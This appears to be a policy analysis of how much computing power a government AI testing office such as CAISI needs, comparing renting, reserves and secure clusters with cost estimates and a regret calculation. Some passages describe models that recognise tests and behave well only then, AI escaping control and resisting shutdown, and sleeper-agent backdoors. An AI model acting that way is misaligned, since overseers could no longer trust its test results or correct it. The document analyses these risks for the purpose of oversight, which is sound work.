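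A second worry is that a testing office may rent from a company whose models it tests. Google and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, both have testing agreements with CAISI. If the office rents from Google to examine a rival's model, Google might see the confidential test questions, which could later help its own models. Renting from a smaller provider avoids the most obvious conflict, but that provider may depend on an AI developer as its main customer. Using several suppliers and secure enclaves would reduce this risk.

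Renting may also fail when the government most needs capacity. Smaller laboratories and companies already struggle to find capacity for advanced research, and Antena 3 notes that large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI developers. A serious AI incident could worsen the shortage, because companies would want more chips to investigate and repair their own systems while the government wanted them for tests. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to put national defence orders ahead of others. But testing would also require a secure room, operators with security clearance and installed tests, which an order would not provide by itself.

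### A reserve for emergencies

A government could arrange extra capacity in advance and use it only in a crisis. The best-known American proposal is the National Strategic Computing Reserve, which a White House science committee outlined in 2021. It would bring together public laboratories, universities and companies that had agreed beforehand to provide computing, software and expertise in an emergency. The idea grew out of a volunteer consortium that gave researchers supercomputer time during the COVID-19 pandemic. The consortium showed that owners of large machines will share them quickly when the cause is clear and popular, but a company might be less willing if the emergency involved its own model.

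A reserve for AI testing would therefore need contracts instead of goodwill. The contracts would have to set the price, the number of GPUs, the delivery deadline and which official can declare an emergency. Providers would want a standby fee, because they would have to interrupt paying customers or keep some machines free. Regular drills would show whether the government's software worked on each provider's chips. A testing office could then keep a small machine or reservation for routine work and use the reserve when a new model needed many more tests than usual.

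Security requirements would limit which emergencies such a reserve could help with. Officials could use ordinary commercial machines to analyze the records of an attack with an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, or to find out quickly whether a newly published model was dangerous. They could not safely put classified questions, or the remaining frontier weights of a company that had suffered a theft, on whatever servers were free. For that work, the government would need sites it had approved before the crisis, with the developers' agreement to use them.

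## How much computing power testing and safety research need

Emergency contracts and plans for a secure cluster or a share of a laboratory's supercomputer all have to specify a number of GPUs. The CAISI+ memo suggests 128 to 512 but gives no calculation. A better estimate starts with the memory a model takes up, then accounts for the hours that tests and experiments need.

### Fitting a model into memory

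A GPU works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so the GPUs running a model need enough memory between them for all of its weights. The minimum number of GPUs, rounded up, is:

(number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ memory per GPU

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2.1 terabytes of memory. It needs at least 27 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, like the standard H100, or eight with 288 gigabytes each, like those in Lux. Retraining takes much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores the direction in which to adjust each weight and running averages of past adjustments. The table shows the minimum for this model and for Kimi K3, the open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights.

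| Use | 1.05 trillion weights, 80 GB GPUs | 1.05 trillion weights, 288 GB GPUs | Kimi K3, 80 GB GPUs | Kimi K3, 288 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running at one byte per weight | 14 | 4 | 35 | 10 |
| Running at two bytes per weight | 27 | 8 | 70 | 20 |
| Retraining every weight | 210 | 59 | 560 | 156 |

In practice a tester needs more memory than the minimum, because a running model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and these take up a lot of space on long tasks. The eight-GPU server holding the smaller model at two bytes per weight would have only about 200 gigabytes left. The tester can use a second server or store each weight in one byte. But lower precision may slightly change the model's answers, so the test results may not match the model's behavior if the developer sells it at full precision.

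With two servers per copy, a cluster of 512 of the larger GPUs could run 32 copies of the trillion-weight model at once, and a cluster of 128 could run eight. Either cluster could also retrain all of the model's weights, but 512 of the older 80-gigabyte GPUs couldn't retrain all of Kimi K3's. Most testers wouldn't need to retrain every weight, because they can bring out a hidden ability by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The case for a cluster of hundreds of GPUs therefore depends on how many tests officials want to run and how fast, because memory needs alone don't justify one.

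### What one test costs

Epoch AI is one of the few testers that publish what they spend. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 unsolved mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The test measures mathematical ability rather than dangerous abilities, but it resembles the harder tests for dangerous abilities because the model works alone for hours with software tools.

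Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. Testing one model on every problem therefore costs at most $20,400. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with a larger budget, and the model solved three more problems. Every successful attempt at those three cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Luck also mattered, as Astra solved two of the three problems in only one of three attempts each. Computing for all attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the standard run. A tester who stopped at the standard run would have found only two of the five solutions.

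Others have since done better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. This shows how far a public score can fall behind what a developer can achieve, but not what spending alone can do, because OpenAI may have used a different model as well as more computing power.

Epoch AI counts spending at the prices developers charge customers. At the rental price used earlier, $4 per GPU-hour, $20,400 would buy 5,100 GPU-hours, which 512 GPUs could supply in ten hours. The $220,000 would buy about 55,000 GPU-hours, or four and a half days on the same 512 GPUs. These conversions are rough because developers' prices include a profit, but developers also keep their chips busier than a testing office could.

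More GPUs shorten a test only if its attempts can run at the same time. If each of the 68 attempts took the full 72 hours, running them one at a time would take 204 days, while running them all at once would take three. The 2026 executive order allows at most 30 days of early access, so the number of attempts a machine can run at once may matter more than its total hours over a year.

### Longer attempts, higher scores

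In tests of cyber abilities, models also solve more tasks with a larger token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

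That is 20 cents per million tokens, far below the $4.50 that CAISI listed for output from GPT-5.4 mini. Most tokens in a long attempt are presumably earlier text that the model rereads, which developers bill at a much lower rate. But a reliable result takes many tasks and several attempts at each. A suite of 200 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $20,000 per model at the average price. Testing a second version without safety filters would double the cost.

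In UK AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Four more doublings, from 50 million to 800 million tokens, would therefore raise the rate by about four times that amount and make each attempt 16 times as expensive. Officials have to decide how large a budget to pay for, and a model that looks safe at one budget may cross a danger threshold at a larger one.

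The token budget also changes how capable a model appears. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a cyber task could be, in hours of skilled human work, for models to still complete it 80% of the time. For the newest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

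| Cyber test | Tokens allowed per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard short tasks | 2.5 million | Comparable scores that understate ability |
| Short tasks with a larger budget | 50 million | More tasks solved, some only near the limit |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks | 100 million | Claude Mythos Preview still improving at the limit |

UK AISI says that without its low cap of 2.5 million, models succeed at its short tasks so often that it can't calculate a time limit. A fixed cap also makes models easier to compare. But an official deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what an attacker with more money could get from it. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the results have stopped improving.

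More tokens don't improve scores on every test. On a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. UK AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model could check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A testing office should therefore use the most computing power on cyber and software tests, and could use much less on question-and-answer tests.

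### How quickly the bill could grow

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model available at any given time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and wrote out more reasoning. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold.

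Applied to the $20,400 Erdős run, these rates give very different budgets two years from now:

| What the tester wants in two years | Yearly change in cost | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| The best model, slowest rise | × 3 | About $184,000 |
| The best model, fastest rise | × 18 | About $6.6 million |
| Today's performance, slowest fall | ÷ 5 | About $800 |
| Today's performance, fastest fall | ÷ 10 | About $200 |

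The upper figure estimates what it might cost to keep testing the best models as thoroughly as their makers can use them. It shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and only five to seven models set a record on each test. On one software test, the average cost across all models barely changed, although some models cost thousands of dollars to run. Epoch AI's own run will also cost no more than $20,400 unless it raises its cap.

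This range is too wide for a testing office to plan around well, which is an argument for keeping some capacity flexible. As the price of a given level of performance falls, dangerous abilities also become cheaper for attackers to use. Officials could reasonably pay for a very expensive test today to learn which abilities criminals may be able to afford in a year or two.

### What safety research uses

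Research on small models needs little computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights in 32 days on a single node of eight GPUs, which is 6,144 GPU-hours. A safety researcher who wanted to train ten versions, each with a different safeguard or different data, would need 61,440 GPU-hours. A cluster of 512 GPUs could finish them in five days. At $4 per GPU-hour, the bill would be about $246,000, which a government could easily afford but a university group would find expensive.

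Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, often needs no training of the model itself. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

operations = 2 × weights in use × tokens

An H100 running well-tuned software can plausibly perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, recording the activity of a 6.9-billion-weight model over a billion tokens takes about ten GPU-hours. The model with 1.05 trillion weights would take about 1,460 GPU-hours, or roughly two days on four H100 servers. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so recording their activity would take less time. Researchers then usually train separate tools to interpret the recordings, often one for each layer of the model, and this can take many times as much computing power as the recording itself.

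For interpretability work on a frontier model, getting the weights and a few servers in one place is harder than getting enough computing time. Researchers need more computing time when they retrain large models repeatedly or test whether a finding about a small model holds at each larger size.

### If AI agents do the research

Automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out safety experiments, could increase the need for computing power much more. UK AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At 20 cents per million tokens, the price in UK AISI's earlier cyber tests, an attempt at a week-long task using one to ten billion tokens would cost $200 to $2,000. According to IFP, a government researcher costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, which is about $6,700 a week.

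Suppose 20 researchers each start ten week-long agent tasks every week. The researchers would cost $7 million a year and the agents between $2.1 million and $20.8 million. At $4 per GPU-hour, the agent spending would pay for about 60 to 600 GPUs running all year. Compute, otherwise a minor expense, would make up between a quarter and three-quarters of the team's spending. These estimates use the cost per token of short cyber tasks, which may well differ from that of safety research.

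They also assume that the extra attempts are useful. Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, so Epoch AI could let Astra fail 172 times on the problems it never solved. Nobody has such a checker for the claim that a model isn't deceiving its users. Even in mathematics, writing a proof that Lean can check can take far more work than writing an ordinary one. An OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof, for example, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI.

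Some safety research produces results that can be checked quickly. An attack on a model's safeguards either gets the forbidden answer or doesn't, so AI agents could try thousands of attacks. This kind of research will probably depend more on compute over time. Where people have to judge the results, adding agents mainly lengthens the queue for the same reviewers, and hiring another reviewer may help more than renting another hundred GPUs.

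### What CAISI has and what it would need

Staff are already the main cost of government testing. In 2026, IFP estimated CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two fiscal years, the second of which ended on September 30. In November the Associated Press reported an allocation of only $10 million a year.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Status |
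|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million | Enacted |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | Estimate |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | Congress has not decided |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | Estimate |
| House Republican bill, 2027 to 2029 | $100 million | Not enacted |

Accounts of the 2027 request for CAISI differ slightly. IFP gives $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The higher figure is probably the better one, because Gates is the budget director of CAISI's parent institute. The Senate's spending bill would give the whole institute $1.1 billion, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, doesn't list an amount for CAISI. The stopgap law that holds the Energy Department at last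 year's funding also covers the rest of the government (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026), so CAISI has presumably not received any increase.

Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass their AI regulation bill before the new Congress begins on January 3. In June, a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only sets how much it may provide.

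IFP's $84 million estimate would cover everything the government's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI in preparing for advanced AI. IFP starts with the cost of staff and their overheads, then adds 10% of that cost for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. That puts staff and overheads at about $71 million and compute at about $5.7 million. At the same ratio, the limited version would have about $1.8 million for compute, and an office with a $10 million budget would have about $680,000.

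At today's prices, $5.7 million would pay for about 280 standard Erdős runs, or 26 campaigns as large as Epoch AI's full set of attempts. An office with $680,000 could afford three such campaigns. Alternatively, $5.7 million would rent about 160 GPUs all year at $4 an hour each. So IFP's figure looks like enough to thoroughly test a few dozen models a year, but CAISI's present budget does not.

IFP ties compute to the size of the staff, but UK AISI's results suggest that it should grow with the abilities of the models. If the cost of an Erdős run rose at the slowest rate consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the same $5.7 million would pay for only 31 runs in two years, and at the fastest rate it would not pay for even one. IFP also expects a finished set of tests to last many years without major changes, but UK AISI says some of the latest models are already at the limit of what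 its short tasks can measure, so staff may have to write new tests more often than IFP assumes.

### Why a secure cluster costs so much more

IFP's compute budget of $5.7 million a year is much smaller than the $155 million to $275 million in the Federation of American Scientists' memo for setting up CAISI+, but that sum covers much more than machines, and chips don't account for most of the difference. At the earlier example price of $50,000 per GPU, the memo's cluster of 128 to 512 GPUs would cost between $6.4 million and $25.6 million to buy. With the purchase spread over four years and ordinary running costs included, IFP's budget would support about 285 GPUs, which is well within the memo's range.

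RAND's lowest estimate for a secure site, $37 million for a proof of concept, is more than the price of all 512 GPUs. Its estimate for an enterprise-scale site starts at $277 million, enough to buy about 5,500 GPUs if all of it went on hardware. Some of that money would buy more machines, but many of the costs of SL-5 protection are nearly the same for 128 GPUs as for 512, so choosing the smallest cluster saves little once a government has decided to build such a site. The government would save much more by keeping work that doesn't need this protection somewhere else.

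### Matching the work to the machine

Running all year, 512 GPUs would supply about 561,000 node-hours, or 16% of Lux's 3.5 million. But an annual total doesn't show whether the GPUs could meet sudden demand. In a 30-day testing window, 512 GPUs could supply about 369,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.5 million at $4 per GPU-hour. That would cover today's large cyber and mathematics tests several times over. A test costing $6.6 million would need about 2,300 GPUs for the whole month, more than half of Lux.

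| Work | GPUs needed at one time | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Short sets of secret questions | 8 to 32 | A small classified machine |
| Long cyber tests with many attempts | Tens to hundreds, for days | Rented GPUs or a share of a large public machine, if the tasks are not classified |
| Recording a large model's internal activity | 8 to 32, for days | The developer's servers, or a public machine for open-weight models |
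| Training small models for comparison | 8 per model, for weeks | A university or NAIRR machine |
| Retraining every weight of a very large model | About 60 to 560 | A dedicated cluster or a large public machine |
| Research by many AI agents | About 60 to 600, all year | A large public machine or reserved cloud capacity |

The tests that most need a secure site often need the least computing power. A set of questions about nuclear weapon design may take only a few hours on one or two servers. The NSA's classified cyber tests are the exception, because they may need hundreds of long attempts. If officials want to run them on a copy of a frontier model within 30 days, a cluster near the top of the memo's range is much easier to justify than one near the bottom.

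## Whether it pays under misalignment, misuse and rivalry

A cluster of the right size can still be a poor investment if it turns out to do little about the main danger, and officials have to commit the money before they know what that danger is. Several organisations have published advice for governments in this position. Most of them don't recommend government compute, and the case for it would be stronger if they all did.

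### What the preparedness reports recommend

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about five problems that might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level intelligence across a wide variety of mental tasks. Three of them concern rivalry. One state might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back. The balance of power might shift more gradually, as some militaries use AI better than others. The race to develop AGI might also start a war, because a state that fears falling behind may misjudge what its rival can do. The misuse problem is AI as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through making a dangerous weapon. The misalignment problem is an AI system that escapes human control and resists being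 turned off.

Mitre does not request compute in his written testimony. In a video about the testimony, he calls for "sufficient compute" for national security staff to experiment with uses of AI, rather than for safety testing.

RAND has also run two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which 10 to 16 people play senior officials advising the President on an AI crisis that usually gets worse halfway through. Three of the resulting reports, all titled *Infinite Potential*, cover one danger each. For misalignment, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) used a huge cyberattack that turns out to come from AI agents no one controls. For misuse, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. For rivalry, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) used news of a Chinese crash programme to reach AGI.

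The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, in November 2025. The report proposes giving CAISI $59.2 million a year, including $34.2 million for 100 staff and $5 million for compute. The compute figure is close to the $5.7 million that IFP's estimate implies. None of the report's nine recommendations is for a dedicated cluster. IFP goes furthest, with several separate hardware proposals among its 23 measures.

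| Source | Main danger | Compute recommended for testing or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre | All three | None |
| Smith and colleagues | Misalignment | None among the main priorities; players wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly |
| Shenk and colleagues | Misuse | None among the main findings; players put biological surveillance first |
| Predd and colleagues | Rivalry | None among the main findings; players wanted officials who could judge technical claims |
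| Egan and colleagues | Cyber and biological misuse, and serious malfunctions | $5 million a year for CAISI |
| IFP | Automated AI research, which could worsen all three | Shared test hardware, a verifiable data centre and a secure cluster |

A recurring aim in these reports is for government to understand AI models better and faster. Compute is one way to achieve this, but only two of the six sources recommend it for this purpose, and only IFP wants new government machines.

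Even if all six sources had recommended compute, this would not prove that it is worthwhile in every future, because the sources aren't independent. Four come from RAND, and IFP takes its cost estimates from RAND and its diagram of a secure cluster from Heim, who has worked there. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, supported both the CNAS report and the RAND centre behind the misalignment exercises. CNAS and RAND say that donors don't influence their findings. That may well be true, but people who share funders and colleagues are also likely to share assumptions. About two-thirds of the 50 players in the misalignment exercises were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, not current or former officials.

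A measure can also help against one danger and make another worse. Mitre stressed this point, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a short account of his argument. A secure cluster, for example, would protect weights from foreign spies, but a rival that couldn't see inside might suspect a weapons programme. To show that a proposal is robust, its advocates have to work out how it performs in each future and compare it with the alternatives, rather than count the reports that mention it.

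### IFP's test for a low-regret measure

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise IFP's proposals and explain how they chose them. A low-regret measure has to meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
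4. It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It doesn't create a new regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

A test cluster meets the first two criteria fairly easily, since it would examine only frontier models and need not delay their release for long. Whether it meets the third depends on its size and how much officials would use it in quiet years.

The fourth criterion is a problem as long as access is voluntary. A cautious company that hands over its weights accepts some risk of theft and perhaps a delay, while a less cautious rival can refuse and release its model sooner. Congress could remove this disadvantage by requiring every developer to take part, but that would create the kind of regulatory power that is a concern under the fifth criterion.

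IFP's secure cluster passed this test, as did 22 other measures, including pathogen surveillance and reform of the electricity grid. A test that so many different proposals pass can rule out the worst ideas but can't show which of the rest to fund. It also doesn't compare a measure with cheaper ways of doing the same job, such as renting.

### If AI acts against its makers' intentions

If AI systems are misaligned, the main benefit of government compute is an independent check on developers. IFP notes that competition may push companies to invest in making models more capable instead of in monitoring and controlling them. Officials with their own compute can repeat a developer's tests, run different ones, and keep testing for longer than the developer would like.

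The exercises suggest a second use for government compute, during a crisis. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Smith and colleagues found that players cared most about identifying the attacker, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, players wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. An analysis that identified the attacker within days could therefore prevent a conflict with the wrong enemy.

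Players also wanted the government to capture copies of the attacking AI and study them quickly. This is a good argument for an isolated machine, because officials couldn't safely run a captured agent on ordinary networks, and they couldn't rely on a developer's servers until they knew whose model it was. But the players weren't sure the government should have this ability in-house, since most AI experts work for private companies.

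They also discussed "no-regret" responses, meaning steps worth taking whoever was behind the attack. These steps, none of which requires a test cluster, were to harden the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Computing power may now achieve more in safety research than it used to. IFP cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. If results like this hold up, a government could make progress on safety while hiring fewer researchers, who are scarce. If AI systems turn out to be misaligned, though, the agents doing the research could be as untrustworthy as the models they study, so people would still have to check their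 work.

The independent check loses much of its value if models can recognise tests. Suppose a test would expose a harmful tendency 80% of the time in a model that behaved naturally. If the model recognises three-quarters of such tests and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes the tendency only 20% of the time. More GPUs don't help much, because the same clues may reveal the test every time. A clean result could even do harm if it leads officials to relax.

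White-box access can partly remedy this, because researchers can look inside the model for signs that it has noticed the test and try to suppress them. The more often models recognise tests, the more a government needs this access and the less it gains from running many black-box tests. It could get access through its own copy of the weights or through tools on the developer's servers.

### If people use AI to do harm

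Tests with secret questions matter most if misuse is the main threat. Egan and colleagues argue that only government expertise and classified data allow a thorough assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Such tests are valuable mainly as a warning. Egan and colleagues point out that once a frontier model shows a new ability, foreign, cheaper or open-weight models reliably acquire it soon afterwards. IFP puts the delay at about eight months. In August 2026 it estimated that by the end of the year Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had marked a jump in cyber abilities. That left the United States about four months to prepare. Testing a model before its release gives defenders more time to find and fix vulnerable software.

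Extra time may help less in biology. IFP notes that attacks are cheaper and quicker to mount than defences such as medical countermeasures, which depend on factories and other physical infrastructure. A few months' warning could help programmers fix a lot of code, but it would do less for a country with no spare capacity to make vaccines. The size of the threat is also uncertain. In mid-2025, AI had no significant measured effect on novices' ability to create biological weapons, though models have kept improving on biology tests since then.

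Across ten sessions of misuse exercises with 119 participants, Shenk and colleagues found that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, ahead of test machines. Players also had to judge whether AI adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and classified tests could help answer that question. But surveillance and testing would compete for the same money. IFP wants $80 million a year for a pathogen early-warning system, and the cheapest enterprise-scale secure site in RAND's estimate would cost as much as funding that system for three and a half years.

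Testers can also reduce misuse by working closely with developers. According to Egan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The companies could then fix the weaknesses, which is more useful than a report after release.

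Once a dangerous model's weights are public, officials can measure the danger and warn the people who might have to deal with it, but they can't recall the copies. A public model can also become more dangerous after it passes a test. Developers can leave hazardous biological data out of training, but IFP says nobody yet has a robust way to stop someone else from adding it later. To find out how dangerous an open-weight model could become, testers have to retrain it as an attacker would. This is one of the few misuse tests that might need hundreds of GPUs, but the results can only guide the defence, because the attacker already has the model.

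### If states compete for the lead

Public weights help officials measure a rival's model, because they can download it and test it without anyone's consent. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in September 2025, using public tests and its own. Egan and colleagues report that CAISI found the models more expensive than leading American ones, more vulnerable to certain attacks, and prone to advancing Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI's 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro contradicted the developer's claim to be only two months behind.

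Governments base policy on these measurements. IFP thinks that, in the best case, the American lead could grow from eight months to over two years with tighter export controls, better protection of model weights and steps to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs. Officials can't tell whether such a policy is working unless they keep measuring the lead. Mitre adds that in a race, states' perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. A reliable test might stop a government from overreacting to an exaggerated claim.

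In the rivalry exercises, players first heard that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached it and asked for government support. Predd and colleagues report that players needed to judge whether such claims were true and whether the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage. A cluster could have helped officials check the American company's claim if the company had cooperated, but it could not have checked the Chinese plan because there was no model to test yet.

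IFP is also unsure whether Chinese developers will publish the weights of models as capable as Mythos. For unpublished models, the United States would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, whether it owned or rented its machines. Renting has worked well so far for published models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Owning the computers has a clearer advantage when officials are searching for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hostile behavior. IFP warns that an adversary could create one by tampering with training data. Officials testing a foreign model for a hidden trigger might not want a cloud company to see which military uses worry them.

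People can still disagree about how to respond to better measurements. In the exercises, players most worried about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or holding China back. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

### Clusters for checking an agreement

Such an understanding would require a way to catch cheating. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say each state has to show that the AI work it declares follows the rules and that it has no undeclared work elsewhere. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify both. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use outside devices that record the data passing between chips or measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers,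 interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Checking the evidence that the outside devices collect may require a small "trusted cluster" that both sides can physically secure. If a state declares that it has trained a certain model, inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work on the trusted cluster to see whether the results match. They then compare the total declared work with what the power readings suggest the data centre could have done. If the figures don't match, the state may have been running something it didn't declare. IFP compares such spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating even though nobody checks every receipt.

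Unlike the other machines that governments might want, a trusted cluster can't be fully under one government's control, because its results would convince the other side only if neither government could tamper with it. It would also be a bad place to work on classified questions about weapons. This adds to IFP's security reasons for keeping the secure cluster and the verifiable data centre separate.

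Verification technology is also immature. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper based on the literature and 18 expert interviews, expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. By IFP's count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. IFP wants shared hardware on which teams can build verification devices and try to break them, and thinks an ideal cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for exposing another team's cheating.

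Much of this investment would be wasted if rivals never reached an agreement. AI companies could still use some of the methods, perhaps to prove to each other that they had left certain dangerous biological data out of training. An agreement could also fail even with perfect verification. Inspectors might confirm that a model stayed below a limit on training compute or scored below a danger threshold, but Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to show that such rules reduce the danger.

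### If progress slows, or outruns the builders

AI might also improve slowly, so that none of the three dangers grows much. IFP thinks a shortage of data could slow progress, or gains in mathematics and programming might not carry over to messier work. In that case, a government that owned a secure cluster would still have to pay its guards while the chips aged and sat idle for much of the year, whereas one that had rented could let the contract end.

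Spending on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruption, keeps more of its value in this future. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse reduce them. Jackson argues that a country that manages these risks well could eventually overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Resilience matters most when AI incidents are severe and spread easily, but it has some value even in the milder futures. Unlike a test cluster, hardened computer networks and pathogen surveillance would also help against ordinary hackers and natural diseases.

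The opposite problem is that AI might advance too quickly for a cluster to be ready. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be able to build its own successor within one or two years. The task force behind the draft SL-5 standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If these timetables hold, the most secure type of site might not open until after officials needed it most.

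Very fast progress would also make the tests less useful. In the most worrying scenarios IFP considers, jumps in ability as large as Mythos's could happen every week or every day. By the end of a 30-day test, the model being tested would already have been replaced several times. Officials might learn more from staff inside the companies who could watch training as it happened.

### A worked example of regret

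One way to compare options across futures is to calculate regret. An option's regret in a given future is the amount by which it falls short of the best option available there:

regret = best available value in that future − value of the option

The values below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that developers supply copies of their weights to a secure cluster, and that renting comes with good access to models on the developers' own systems. Doing nothing has a value of zero in every future.

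| Option | Misalignment | Misuse | Rivalry | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Rent, with developer access | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Secure cluster | 7 | 8 | 6 | −1 | 2 |

The cluster scores highest in all three dangerous futures, so its regret there is zero. If progress is slow, it scores −1 and renting scores 1, so the cluster's regret is 2. Renting scores 3 points below the cluster in each dangerous future, and doing nothing scores 8 points below it under misuse.

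On these numbers, the cluster is a low-regret option because it is never more than 2 points behind the best option. It isn't a no-regret option, because doing nothing scores higher in the slow future. Renting is a no-regret option because it never scores below zero, but its largest regret is higher than the cluster's. An official would rent to avoid ever wasting money, or build the cluster to avoid being badly unprepared.

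This ranking is fragile. If the cluster scored below −2 in the slow future, perhaps because the government had built an enterprise-scale site, its largest regret would exceed renting's. Adding another option can also change the order. Suppose that spending on resilience scored 3 in the slow future and never beat the cluster in the other futures. The cluster's largest regret would rise to 4, while renting's would stay at 3. Leaving resilience out of the comparison may therefore make the cluster look better than it should.

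The calculation also ignores delays. Suppose a late cluster scores −1 because the government has paid for it and got nothing. Under misalignment, a cluster then beats renting on average only if it has at least a 63% chance of opening in time. The threshold is 67% under misuse and 57% under rivalry.

The biggest change comes if developers refuse to put their models' weights on the cluster. Officials can then use it only for open-weight models and general research. The scores for renting stay the same, because testers can still reach closed models through the developers' systems.

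| Option, if developers withhold weights | Misalignment | Misuse | Rivalry | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rent, with developer access | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Secure cluster | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Renting is now the best choice in every future, so officials no longer need to guess which danger is coming. The cluster's largest regret is still 2, but that figure alone doesn't show that the cluster has gone from the best choice in three futures to the best in none.

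The reversal shows that the cluster's value depends more on an agreement with developers than on which danger turns out to be the main one. If the four futures are equally likely, the cluster beats renting on average only if officials see at least a 46% chance that developers will hand over their weights. Building the cluster doesn't make developers more willing to share, but officials can raise that chance beforehand by negotiating agreements or asking Congress for the power to require access.

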